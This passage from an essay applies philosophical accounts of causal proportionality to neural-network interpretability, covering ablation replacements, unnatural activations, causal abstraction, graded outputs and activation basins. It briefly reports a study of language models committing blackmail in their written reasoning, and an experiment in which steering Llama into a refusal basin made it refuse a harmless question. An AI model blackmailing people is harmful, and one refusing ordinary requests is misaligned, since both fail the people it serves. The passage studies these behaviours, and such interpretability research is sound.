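| Mean, mostly scarlet reds | 0.65 | output stays | output changes |
| Resample, either distribution | varies | changes half the time | changes half the time |

When h is set to 0, it seems to matter for scarlet but not for cyan, and when it is set to the second average, 0.65, the reverse seems true. None of the eight colours gives h either value.

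In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put these replacements on a single scale. They take two inputs that should get opposite answers and assign +1 to the activation on the actual input and −1 to the activation on its partner. Every other value is placed on the line through these two points, with 0 at the midpoint. In the colour network, setting h to zero in a run on scarlet is a dose of 0 if the partner is cyan, but −0.6 if the partner is yellow. If we used crimson as the partner, even though it gets the same answer as scarlet, the dose would be −7. How extreme a change it is to set h to zero therefore depends on which input the researcher compares with scarlet.

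They then applied a range of doses, some far beyond the partner's value, to one or two important neurons in each of four language models that were judging statements true or false. In Gemma, a later neuron lowered the model's margin for the correct answer by 2.1 in ordinary runs, but raised it by as much as 3.9 at strong enough doses. Between +1 and −1, where natural activations lie, the response was close to a straight line, and 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero. The line lets a reader work out what a milder or stronger change in this range would do, whereas a single ablation gives only one point on it. Reporting the line also comes closer to Woodward's standard of showing the full pattern of dependence.

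### States the network never reaches by itself

Patching in an activation from a real run may still create an unnatural state, because the rest of the network stays as it was. Suppose all red patches are round and all others are square, and a second unit represents shape. Patching only h from a run on a cyan square into a run on a scarlet circle makes the network represent a cyan circle, which no input contains.

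Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that it is hard to avoid producing unnatural activations when an intervention combines values from different natural ones. If the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r, combining the first unit's value at the rightmost point with the second unit's value at the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The only convex shapes that always contain such combinations are boxes whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

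A value outside the natural range is sometimes harmless. Grant and colleagues give the example of a part of a network that affects the output only through its sign, as h does. Setting h to 0.65 correctly shows that values above 0 produce a peck, even though no colour gives that value.

In their harmful example, a small network classifies inputs as A or B, and it answers A if any of three later units is active. The first two units respond to different A inputs, while the third is inactive on every natural input. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the A and B activations. The answer changes to A, but for one of the two B inputs only because the third unit switches on. She would conclude that she had found how the network recognises an A, but she would have found a hidden pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. If we move the altered activation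 to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, which is their average, all three units are inactive and the network does not classify it as an A.

Departures from natural activations are common in real networks. Grant and colleagues found them with three popular methods, two of which they tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In a separate artificial task with ten classes, they trained one intervention only to produce the right output and another to stay close to natural activations. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the first produced activations further from natural ones, at a distance of 0.032 compared with 0.007. When they applied trained interventions to new classes, those that had produced larger distances tended to be less accurate, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

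Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, raises the problem more sharply. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under fairly general assumptions that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. Prompts are made of discrete words, so the activations they can produce are separate points, and a shifted point almost certainly falls between them. The same would usually be true of a shift too small to affect the output, so the proof leaves open whether steering makes the model behave unnaturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers more direct evidence. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line moved activations off the surface on which natural ones lie. Steering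 along the surface gave outputs more like the model's ordinary ones.

### How far the conclusions change

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared replacements for ablated components in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something. The aim was to find backup components, which take over when others fail. Ranking components by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zero, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method designed to find backups, which ranks components conditionally, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all three replacements. So part of the apparent sensitivity to the replacement came from ablating components one at a time, which is a poor way to find backups.

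Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the connections that five language models use to copy a word from earlier in a text. They searched separately with common and rare words, and tested whether connections found for only one group of words helped with that group more than with the others. The advantage was small but statistically significant in every model with resampling, not significant in any model with mean replacement, and practically absent with zero replacement. They conclude that resampling had produced the advantage.

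I am not sure the larger models support this. Here are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the connections in two of the models:

| Model | Replacement | Same words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | resample | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-160m | mean | 40.1 | 38.6 |
| Pythia-160m | zero | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Pythia-1b | resample | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1b | mean | 42.7 | 35.8 |
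| Pythia-1b | zero | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In Pythia-1b, zero ablation left almost no copying to compare. The gap is larger under mean ablation than under resampling, but too variable to be significant. The smaller model is better evidence for their view. Their main conclusion, that these connections help all words almost equally, is safer because most of the benefit carried over under both resampling and mean ablation.

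Other results are more reassuring. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that in protein language models the choice of replacement inputs affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that interventions at two neighbouring positions in the text pushed activations a similar distance from their natural range, but only interventions at one of them markedly changed the model's reported confidence. That distance alone therefore can't explain the effect, though a hidden pathway that starts at only one of the positions still could.

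Unnatural alternatives can also hide a cause. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in the written reasoning of language models that had an opportunity to commit blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from elsewhere made little difference, and the models often ignored them or soon overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point reduced the blackmail rate by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence.

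### Choosing alternatives for a purpose

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, separate what the researcher decides from what the network determines. The researcher has to decide which questions about interventions her explanation should answer, how much each question matters, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. Once she has decided, the network determines which explanation does best, though there may be a tie. This is close to Woodward's view of the explanandum, except that the question now also includes the alternatives to the cause.

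Sometimes the purpose of an explanation almost completely determines which alternatives count. An engineer who plans to delete a unit should set it to zero, even if the resulting state is unnatural, because that is the change she will make. Someone assessing whether users could talk a model into misbehaving needs to consider states that prompts can produce, and Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that prompts could cause the misbehavior. To explain how a network usually behaves for its users, we should resample from inputs like theirs, and we can use a record of those inputs to estimate the probabilities of the alternatives.

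One replacement is not enough to show that a detail is irrelevant, because conditional irrelevance covers every value that leaves the coarse variable unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the researchers wanted to be able to replace any supposedly irrelevant unit with any value it had taken during training. They found this much harder to achieve than replacing the unit with its average, so they settled for the average.

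Weber's two conditions are also useful for testing interventions on networks. The first is that a realistic input could have produced the altered activation, and the second is that the rest of the network still works in its usual way. We can check the first by comparing the distance between altered and natural activations with the distances among natural ones. The second is harder to check, but we can look for units that switch on only under the intervention. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds a control that makes other changes of the same size at the same place. If those changes do as much damage, we learn little from the original result about the particular feature removed.

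Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state which interventions a claim covers, since an ablation directly supports only a claim about that ablation on the prompts tested. If a record showed that the colour network only ever receives scarlet and cyan cards, we could ignore crimson when predicting next week's outputs, but not when explaining how the output depends on h, because that explanation also covers values of h that no card produces.

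## Which variables may compete?

We use proportionality to pick the best candidate from a set, so the result depends on which candidates we allow. In the colour network, we could allow every group of h's values as a candidate and Yablo's principle still gave "h is above 0", because the output depended only on h. But most effects can come about in several ways, and then an odd enough candidate can be selected over the sensible one.

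### Red, or has a worm on it

McGrath (1998) raised this problem for Yablo in *Proportionality and mental causation*. In Jäger's version, Sophie pecks at red targets and at any target with a worm on it. This time, she pecks at a red target without a worm. Every red target also meets a weaker condition, that it is red or has a worm on it. On Yablo's loose notion of a part, this condition is therefore part of the target's being red. To test whether red was required, we remove the red but keep the weaker condition. The target must then have a worm on it, so Sophie still pecks. "Red or has a worm on it" therefore screens off red, and red is no longer the cause.

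Anything else that would make her peck, such as a muscle spasm, raises the same problem. On List and Menzies' test, red is still a cause in this case, but so is the disjunction, since Sophie would not have pecked at a target with neither feature. Every ordinary cause would then be accompanied by many disjunctive ones.

Jäger's repair of Yablo's theory therefore excludes badly disjunctive events. David Lewis had excluded them for a similar reason. If Fred's talking makes Ted laugh, Fred's talking-or-walking also occurred, but Lewis did not want to count it as another cause of the laughter. Jäger adapts his definition of a bad disjunction from one by Rae Langton and Lewis that relies on degrees of naturalness. An event is badly disjunctive if we can divide it into alternatives that are all much more natural than the event. Red targets resemble one another, and so do targets with worms, but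 a red target may have nothing relevant in common with a blue one that has a worm on it.

McGrath had considered a similar defence and rejected it. Many different brain states can underlie pain, and the best reason for calling pain a determinable of those states may be that it is their disjunction. A ban on disjunctions would then exclude pain too. Jäger replies that pain is a good disjunction because it is at least as natural as the very detailed neural states that might realize it, and arguably more so. This answers McGrath, but it makes the case for mental causes depend on a judgement about naturalness, and someone who doubts that pain causes anything may also doubt that it is a natural category.

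We also have to apply the standard of naturalness before we compare candidates for proportionality. In 2003 Yablo instead proposed rejecting a property as too weak if some stronger and more natural property is better proportioned to the effect. Jäger points out that this does not exclude "red or has a worm on it". Red is more natural than the disjunction, but it is not better proportioned to Sophie's pecking, because she still pecks at something that is not red but has a worm on it.

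The condition "h is above 0" is itself a disjunction of the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and it seems a good one because those values are adjacent. If the network also pecked at cyan, "h is above 0 or exactly −4" would screen off RED, but it looks like a bad disjunction because of how we numbered the colours. If cyan were numbered 5, the same colours would form an unbroken range. Franklin-Hall likewise notes that whether something counts as disjunctive depends on the language we use to describe it.

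### One variable for red, food, tickling and electricity

Franklin-Hall objects to Woodward's account. In her example, a pigeon pecks if it sees red, gets food, has its chin tickled or receives an electrical stimulus to its cerebellum. She constructs a variable with one value for when at least one of these things happens and another for when none does. This variable matches the pecking one-to-one and covers more possibilities than RED, so it seems bound to rank above RED on a standard that rewards coverage.

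The same problem arises outside the pigeon example. An ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes. The lumped alternative is that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. That covers more of the ways rabbits can become scarce, but leaves open which of them happened.

Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could exclude such variables. A causal relationship is more stable if it holds under a wider range of background conditions. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is light, while food might do so only if moving air carries its smell. The relationship between the lumped variable and pecking depends on all these conditions, so it is less stable than the one between red and pecking. But we can write the conditions into the variable, as "red with the lights on, or food with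 enough moving air, or …". The new relationship holds whatever the background conditions are, but it is still uninformative.

Woodward replies that the lumped variable combines two separate variables as if they were values of one. A cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 kg and 20 kg, so these are two values of one variable. But a pigeon can see a red card while being tickled, or have either experience without the other, so red and tickling are separate variables. A causal diagram should therefore give each its own arrow to pecking. Separate arrows also let us say what would happen if one route failed. If we blindfolded the pigeon, red cards would no longer make it peck, but tickling still would.

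To see the difference in the colour network, we can add a second input for tickling. This input sets a second hidden unit, t, to 1 when it is on and to 0 when it is off. The output is now "peck" if h is above 0 or t is 1. The variable LUMP is "on" in those cases and "off" otherwise. We can cut the path from either hidden unit to the output by setting the weight on that connection to 0.

| Input | LUMP | Both paths intact | Path from h cut | Path from t cut |
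|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, tickled | on | peck | peck | peck |
| red, not tickled | on | peck | no peck | peck |
| not red, tickled | on | peck | peck | no peck |
| not red, not tickled | off | no peck | no peck | no peck |

While both paths are intact, LUMP predicts the output perfectly. Once we cut the path from h, "on" covers two cases that get a peck and one that doesn't, so we can no longer reliably predict the output from LUMP. We can still predict it from a model with RED and TICKLE as separate variables, because we can delete the arrow from RED and keep the arrow from TICKLE.

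The formal measures would not detect this. If all 16 combinations of colour and tickling are equally likely, LUMP scores 1 on Gebharter and Eronen's ratio, while RED and TICKLE together score only 0.41. Causal feature learning, applied to the two hidden units together, would also produce LUMP, because it groups states that have the same effect. With both methods, somebody has to decide beforehand which variables to keep apart.

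Franklin-Hall anticipated the reply that we could use several variables instead of one. She objects that an explanation with several variables could replace RED with the scarlet-or-cyan variable and do just as well. But that explanation would need a second colour variable to cover crimson and blue. Woodward's rule, which also keeps tickling separate from colour, forbids this. A card can't be scarlet and crimson all over, so these shades must be values of a single variable.

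The rule is still incomplete because Woodward gives no general account of when we may combine variables. Separate manipulability can't be the whole test, because he accepts temperature as a good variable even though we could in principle move each molecule of a gas separately. In a neural network, a researcher can set every activation separately, so a strict version of the rule would forbid any variable that summarises a whole layer.

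The reply also relies on questions about what would happen if part of the mechanism, such as the threshold, were different. Those are the questions on which EXACT does better than RED. Woodward can exclude LUMP by counting such questions, but he then has to explain why they don't also favour more detail about h.

### A network that counts letters

Researchers who study neural networks have even more variables to choose from, because they can recode the activations before they look for variables in them. A common way to test a hypothesis about a network is to compare it with an algorithm, a procedure with named intermediate steps. The researcher

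1. chooses a map that translates a layer's activations into new numbers, and assigns some of those numbers to a variable in the algorithm;
2. runs the network on two inputs, and replaces the variable's numbers in one run with those from the other;
3. translates the result back into activations and lets the network finish; and
4. checks whether the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

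Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that pass. If it is high, researchers often conclude that the network implements the algorithm, a relation they call causal abstraction.

The weak point is the map. Suppose somebody claims that the original colour network first computes two variables, LETTERS and MATCH. LETTERS is whether the colour's name has an odd or even number of letters. MATCH is "yes" for reds with odd names and other colours with even names, and "no" for the rest. On this theory, the network then combines the two as follows.

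| LETTERS | MATCH | Colours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd | yes | scarlet, crimson, vermilion | peck |
| even | no | maroon | peck |
| even | yes | yellow, blue, cyan | no peck |
| odd | no | green | no peck |

This absurd algorithm gives the right output for all eight colours. To test it, we run the network on scarlet and replace the value of LETTERS with the one from a run on cyan. LETTERS is now even and MATCH is still "yes", so the algorithm predicts "no peck". To make the swap in the network, we look up a colour with that combination, such as blue, and patch in its activation, −3. The output is "no peck", as predicted. Every combination belongs to at least one colour, so all 64 possible swaps pass. But all the information about spelling is in our lookup table, and none of it is in the network.

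Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen very generally. Their maps have to be reversible, so they must also preserve whatever else is needed to recover the original activations, but they may otherwise be as complicated as we like. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
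- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the values the algorithm would have produced and then return activations that give the required output.

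### Networks that have not learned the task

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained and tested maps, including on networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover.

In one task, a small three-layer network received four short lists of numbers. It had to output "true" if the first two lists were equal and the last two were equal, or if neither pair was equal. It learned to do this with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, which here only rotate or reflect the activations, the algorithms that compute these equalities fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, they fitted every layer almost perfectly. The variables' apparent location in the network therefore depended on the kind of map. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached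 over 80%.

The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was 100% for models of every size before any training, and it fell after training for the two smallest.

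The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Maps of intermediate complexity also began to work as training progressed, which suggests that training made the relevant information easier to extract. So a perfect score from a complex map is very weak evidence that a network uses an algorithm, though how simple a map can be and still get that score may be informative.

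Two results count against reading the theorem too broadly. An algorithm that copied the first list of numbers stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, with every map, probably because the non-linear map was still not powerful enough. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names.

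### Several perfect explanations

More than one explanation can get a high score even when nobody recodes the layer first. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation of a certain kind. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

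There are different ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. We could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or we could check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then interpret the circuit's units. They found several circuits that made no errors, and more than one consistent interpretation of the same circuit. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in groups of units. They tried only two algorithms on the exclusive-or network, and both reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, each in more than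 one place.

Two algorithms with different intermediate steps are rival accounts of what a process is, whereas RED and EXACT are both true of the same process. Finding one algorithm in two places is less worrying, because a network might contain two copies of it.

An exclusive-or network has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could distinguish the algorithms. A larger task would provide more swaps, but a larger network would also contain too many candidate circuits for anyone to check them all. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might settle for any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. If we want a unique explanation, we need stricter tests or several kinds of evidence.

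### What should we exclude?

Requiring variables to be natural would exclude LETTERS if we could say what makes a variable natural. Franklin-Hall worries that philosophers will take the natural variables from the sciences, so that their theory only repeats choices scientists have already made. There is not yet a settled science of neural networks to take them from.

She is also wary of John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. The right explanation would then change whenever somebody invented a new instrument. For networks, it would also depend on who was asking, since a researcher can set any activation but a user can only change the prompt.

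Woodward's weaker requirement, that separate variables can take any combination of values, doesn't exclude the letter-counting theory. All four combinations of LETTERS and MATCH occur, and we can change LETTERS while leaving MATCH alone. The two variables share a single connection to the output, so unlike with red and tickling, we can't cut one path and keep the other. But in a large network, many genuine features probably share units and connections too. If we instead treat LETTERS and MATCH as one variable with four values, RED is coarser and predicts the output just as well, so the recoding fails Fang and Zhang's test.

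A rule that allows only linear maps is easier to apply. With a single activation, such a map can only leave h as it is or reverse its sign, so it can't separate LETTERS from MATCH. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer. If we allow more complex maps, we have to decide how much accuracy a map must gain to justify its added complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do that. Researchers disagreed about the same trade-off for programs trained to decode information from activations, and never resolved it.

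Testing on new inputs is more practical. If we gave the colour network a ninth colour, "h is above 0" would predict the output from whatever activation the new colour produced, while the lookup table for LETTERS would have no entry for that colour. The maps that failed on new names failed similarly. But Sutter and colleagues' maps did work on new examples that resembled their training data, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. A researcher can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of her network. If the same kind of map does equally well there, its score is no evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

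## Continuous and graded activations

So far the colour network has either pecked or not pecked, but the outputs of trained networks usually vary by degree. A language model, for example, gives a probability to every word that could come next. To see how proportionality copes with such effects, we can replace the network's threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

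p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ).

The network now pecks with probability p.

| Input | h | p |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 4 | 0.98 |
| crimson | 3 | 0.95 |
| maroon | 2 | 0.88 |
| vermilion | 1 | 0.73 |
| yellow | −1 | 0.27 |
| green | −2 | 0.12 |
| blue | −3 | 0.05 |
| cyan | −4 | 0.02 |

RED no longer determines the output. If we know only that the input is red, p may be anything from 0.73 to 0.98, so a guess in the middle could be wrong by up to 0.13. That is still much better than guessing 0.5 without knowing the colour, which could be wrong by up to 0.48. The next table compares three variables, assuming the eight colours are equally likely. Its third column gives the share of p's variance (the average squared distance from its mean) that each variable accounts for.

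| Variable | Largest error in predicting p | Share of variance | Bits about whether the network pecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | 0 | 100% | 0.56 |
| RED | 0.13 | 94% | 0.49 |
| SCARLET | 0.47 | 21% | 0.12 |

The figure of 94% suggests that the network is still nearly a switch, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If p rose in a straight line with h, nothing in the network would resemble a switch, and RED would still account for 83% of the variance. RED also benefits from a gap in the inputs, since no colour gives h a value between −1 and 1. If every value from −4 to 4 were equally likely, RED's share would fall to 85% and its largest error would rise to 0.24. (The old threshold is a limiting case. If we multiplied h by 5 in the formula, RED would predict p for the eight colours to within 0.004.)

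### Proportional up to a tolerance

No two colours now give the same p, so only EXACT passes Fang and Zhang's test. To rescue coarser variables we have to say how much error we will accept. Call a variable proportional up to a tolerance t if it covers all the inputs and

1. for each of its values, some single number is within t of every p that the value can produce; and
2. no variable with fewer values meets condition 1.

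As the tolerance shrinks, the best grouping becomes finer.

| Tolerance | Groups | Which colours go together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | all eight |
| 0.13 | 2 | the four reds; the four others |
| 0.06 | 4 | scarlet, crimson and maroon; vermilion; yellow; green, blue and cyan |
| 0.02 | 6 | scarlet and crimson; maroon; vermilion; yellow; green; blue and cyan |
| 0.01 | 8 | none |

Vermilion and yellow split off first because their inputs are near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. Scarlet and crimson stay together longest because their inputs fall where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

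If we tolerate small differences in effect, the best grouping may not be unique. When we require exactly equal effects, two states that match a third must also match each other, but this need not hold when effects are only roughly equal. At a tolerance of 0.1, maroon can join scarlet and crimson or it can join vermilion, but the four reds are too spread out to form one group. Green can likewise join either of two groups among the other colours, so four groupings tie under the definition.

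The result also depends on the scale. The odds of a peck are about 55 to 1 for scarlet, 20 to 1 for crimson and 7 to 1 for maroon, and the natural logarithm of these odds is h. On that scale maroon is as far from crimson as vermilion is from maroon, and RED accounts for only 83% of the variance, as it did with the straight line. Someone who cares about rare failures has good reason to use the logarithm, because a failure rate of 12% is very different from one of 2%. Kinney proposes asking what the finer variable is worth to a person making a decision, which could settle both the scale and the tolerance, but only for that person's decision.

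Sometimes we need no tolerance. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, translate a small network of 13 real-valued variables exactly into a circuit of two-valued ones. One variable in the circuit records whether two hidden activations are equal, and another records whether the output is at most 0. The translation can be exact because they group the values of the output as well as those of the hidden units. But the slightest noise in one of the two hidden activations would make them unequal.

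### What survives of each version

Yablo's principle needs the least repair when the effect is the probability p itself. Being above one half is part of p's being 0.98, much as being red is part of being scarlet. "h is above 0" is proportional to p's being above one half, while the exact value of p requires the exact value of h. If we report p to only two decimal places, we accept a range of values for h, and the width of that range depends on the colour. Any h between 3.66 and 4.18 gives a p that rounds to 0.98, while only values between 0.97 and 1.02 give one that rounds to 0.73. An explanation of the output for scarlet can therefore be ten times less precise about h than one for vermilion.

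The principle is harder to apply to the peck. Suppose the network receives scarlet and pecks. If h had been above 0 but not 4, the network would very probably still have pecked, since with h at 3 it would have pecked with probability 0.95. But Yablo's screening off requires that the effect *would* still have occurred. To use it here, we have to decide how high the probability must be to meet that requirement.

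List and Menzies's account has a more basic difficulty, because its conditionals concern the presence and absence of a property, and "absent" has no single meaning for a magnitude. The probability p is never absent. We can count the effect as present when p is above some cut-off, but then which cause matches it depends on the cut-off. The matching cause is "h is above 0" for a cut-off of 0.5 and "h is above 2.2" for a cut-off of 0.9. At the higher cut-off, RED fails the positive conditional for scarlet once the innermost sphere is wide enough to include maroon.

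If h can take any value, there is no closest situation where h is not 4, and so no smallest sphere that contains one, because 3.9 is closer to 4 than 3 is, 3.99 is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis worded his own rule to avoid this problem. Roughly, it requires only that the consequent hold in all the relevant situations within some distance of the actual one. SCARLET still fails under this rule, since values of h very close to 4 keep p above any of these cut-offs.

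A cause can also become sensitive to its realization near the cut-off. Suppose the effect is a p of at least 0.7, which requires h to be at least 0.85. Scarlet's h could fall by 3.15 before the effect disappeared, but vermilion's could fall by only 0.15. In the run on vermilion, RED is therefore enough for the effect only if the innermost sphere is very small. As with crimson and the threshold of 2.5, the relation would still count as realization-insensitive under List and Menzies' definition. The slope of the sigmoid is more informative. Lowering h by 0.1 lowers p by about 0.002 for scarlet and 0.02 for vermilion, so p is about ten times as sensitive to h in the vermilion run.

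Woodward's (P*) applies to magnitudes as it stands, and an equation like Shapiro and Sober's is a good way to state a dependence. But EXACT and RED no longer tie, because EXACT and the sigmoid together give p for every colour, whereas RED leaves out how p varies among the reds. Conditional irrelevance also fails. All 12 pairs of colours that share a value of RED now differ in p, by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.77 for the 16 pairs that don't share one. Woodward allows exceptions if they are rare. Here every such pair is an exception, though most of the differences are small, so he would also have to allow exceptions that are small. I think he could do so without giving up anything he cares about, but his account would then include a tolerance too.

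The information measures also break the tie. If the effect is the peck, the difference is small, with RED carrying 0.49 bits about it and EXACT 0.56. Gebharter and Eronen's proportionality ratio is still higher for RED, at 0.32 against 0.16. If the effect is p itself, EXACT carries 3 bits about it and RED only 1, even though RED accounts for 94% of the variance in p. Bits measure how many values we can tell apart but don't reflect how far apart those values are, so they are a poor guide to whether a loss of detail matters.

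Suppose h is continuous and equally likely to have any value from −4 to 4. If we divide that range into steps of 1, h carries 3 bits. With steps of 0.1 it carries 6.3 bits, and with steps of 0.01 it carries 9.6. Since the exact p reveals the exact h, the mutual information between them is infinite, and RED's single bit is a negligible share of it. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the figure for a real network would be finite, but it would depend mostly on the number format.

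We therefore have to state either a resolution, as with the steps, or an amount of noise. If the signal and the noise both follow bell curves, the standard formula is

I = ½ log₂(1 + variance of the signal / variance of the noise).

A signal with ten times the standard deviation of the noise carries 3.3 bits. Making the noise ten times smaller raises this to 6.6. A statement that one activation carries so many bits about another means little until we know which noise or resolution the researcher chose. (The problem does not arise for the peck, which never supplies more than 1 bit.)

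### Regions where little changes

All this would matter less if trained networks behaved more like switches than the sigmoid does. If an output barely changed while an activation varied within some region, but changed sharply at the region's edge, we could explain the output by naming the region.

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reported such behaviour in an early language model. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in newer ones. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Janiak and colleagues took this list after the first layer, at the last word of one prompt, and moved it in a straight line towards the list from another prompt. At 50 points along the line, they measured how far the final layer's activations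 had shifted.

For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the shift stayed small at first, jumped in the middle and then levelled off. On such a path the model typically crossed one sharp boundary, while hundreds or thousands of its internal units changed sign. Models with random weights showed no jump. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper as training went on and as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence for a variable with a few separate values, one for each region, and suggests that training produces the regions.

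The same experiments also showed the shift growing at a nearly steady rate for similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues took this to mean that both prompts lie in one region. But they divided each curve by its own final value, so we can't tell from a steady slope whether the total change was small enough to ignore. If mist and dust lead to noticeably different next words, a variable that records only the region omits information that affects the output.

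Whether an activation looks like a switch also depends on where we measure its effect. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that flat regions, or plateaus, are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement, citing *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025). The same activation could therefore be a nearly binary cause of the final output and a graded cause of the next layer's activations.

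Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied six models, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had found Gemma to be an exception to the pattern. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, until the effect many layers later passed a threshold. They took the angle of rotation at that point as the edge of the plateau. They abandoned a single threshold for all directions because, on one measure, some directions were about 70 times as sensitive as others. Instead, they found the largest response for each direction in a pair and set the pair's threshold at half the smaller one. The edge of a plateau therefore depends partly on how large an effect the threshold allows, though halving or doubling the threshold did not change their conclusions.

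They wanted to know whether the plateau has a special shape along directions that stand for recognisable features. Take the directions for wealth and gender. Let A and B be the amounts of change that reach the edge along each direction alone, and let a and b be the amounts in a mixture of the two. They fitted the edge with

(a/A)ᵏ + (b/B)ᵏ = 1.

If k is 2, only the overall size of the change matters after we scale each direction by its own limit. If k is very large, the two directions act independently, and a mixture has no effect until one of them reaches its own limit. For wealth and gender, k was 2.40. The median over 318 pairs of such contrasts was 2.30, while random directions gave 2.02.

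The difference from 2 is consistent, but its effect is small. In an even mixture, each part reaches the edge at 71% of its own limit if k is 2, at 74% if k is 2.3, and at 100% if the two are independent switches. So the measured plateau is much closer to a smooth response in many dimensions than to a set of switches. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their figure is probably too low, because their directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network whose features they knew, k was between 3 and 3.4, which would still mean only about 80%. They also acknowledge that plateaus may have nothing to do with correcting errors in particular features. Their results support a graded, multi-dimensional variable in which some directions count for slightly more than others.

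The strongest recent evidence for separate regions comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved activations around circles, again keeping their length constant, and measured how quickly the output of a later layer changed. Activations from real text lay in "basins" where the output changed slowly, separated by barriers where it changed quickly. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished pairs of real activations from pairs of artificial ones with a score between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

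Some basins matched recognisable categories. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and those from compliant answers in another. When Finlayson and colleagues pushed the activation at the first position of an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. This supports treating refusal and compliance as two values of one variable, though one request is a small sample. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek each had a basin, so the variable for language has several values.

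They tested whether the basins matter by steering English text towards Chinese. Ordinary steering uses the same strength for every activation, but their adaptive method chose the strength that would move each activation to the slowest-changing point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows the percentage of next tokens (words or pieces of words) in each script. The rest, such as punctuation, belong to neither.

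| Method | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
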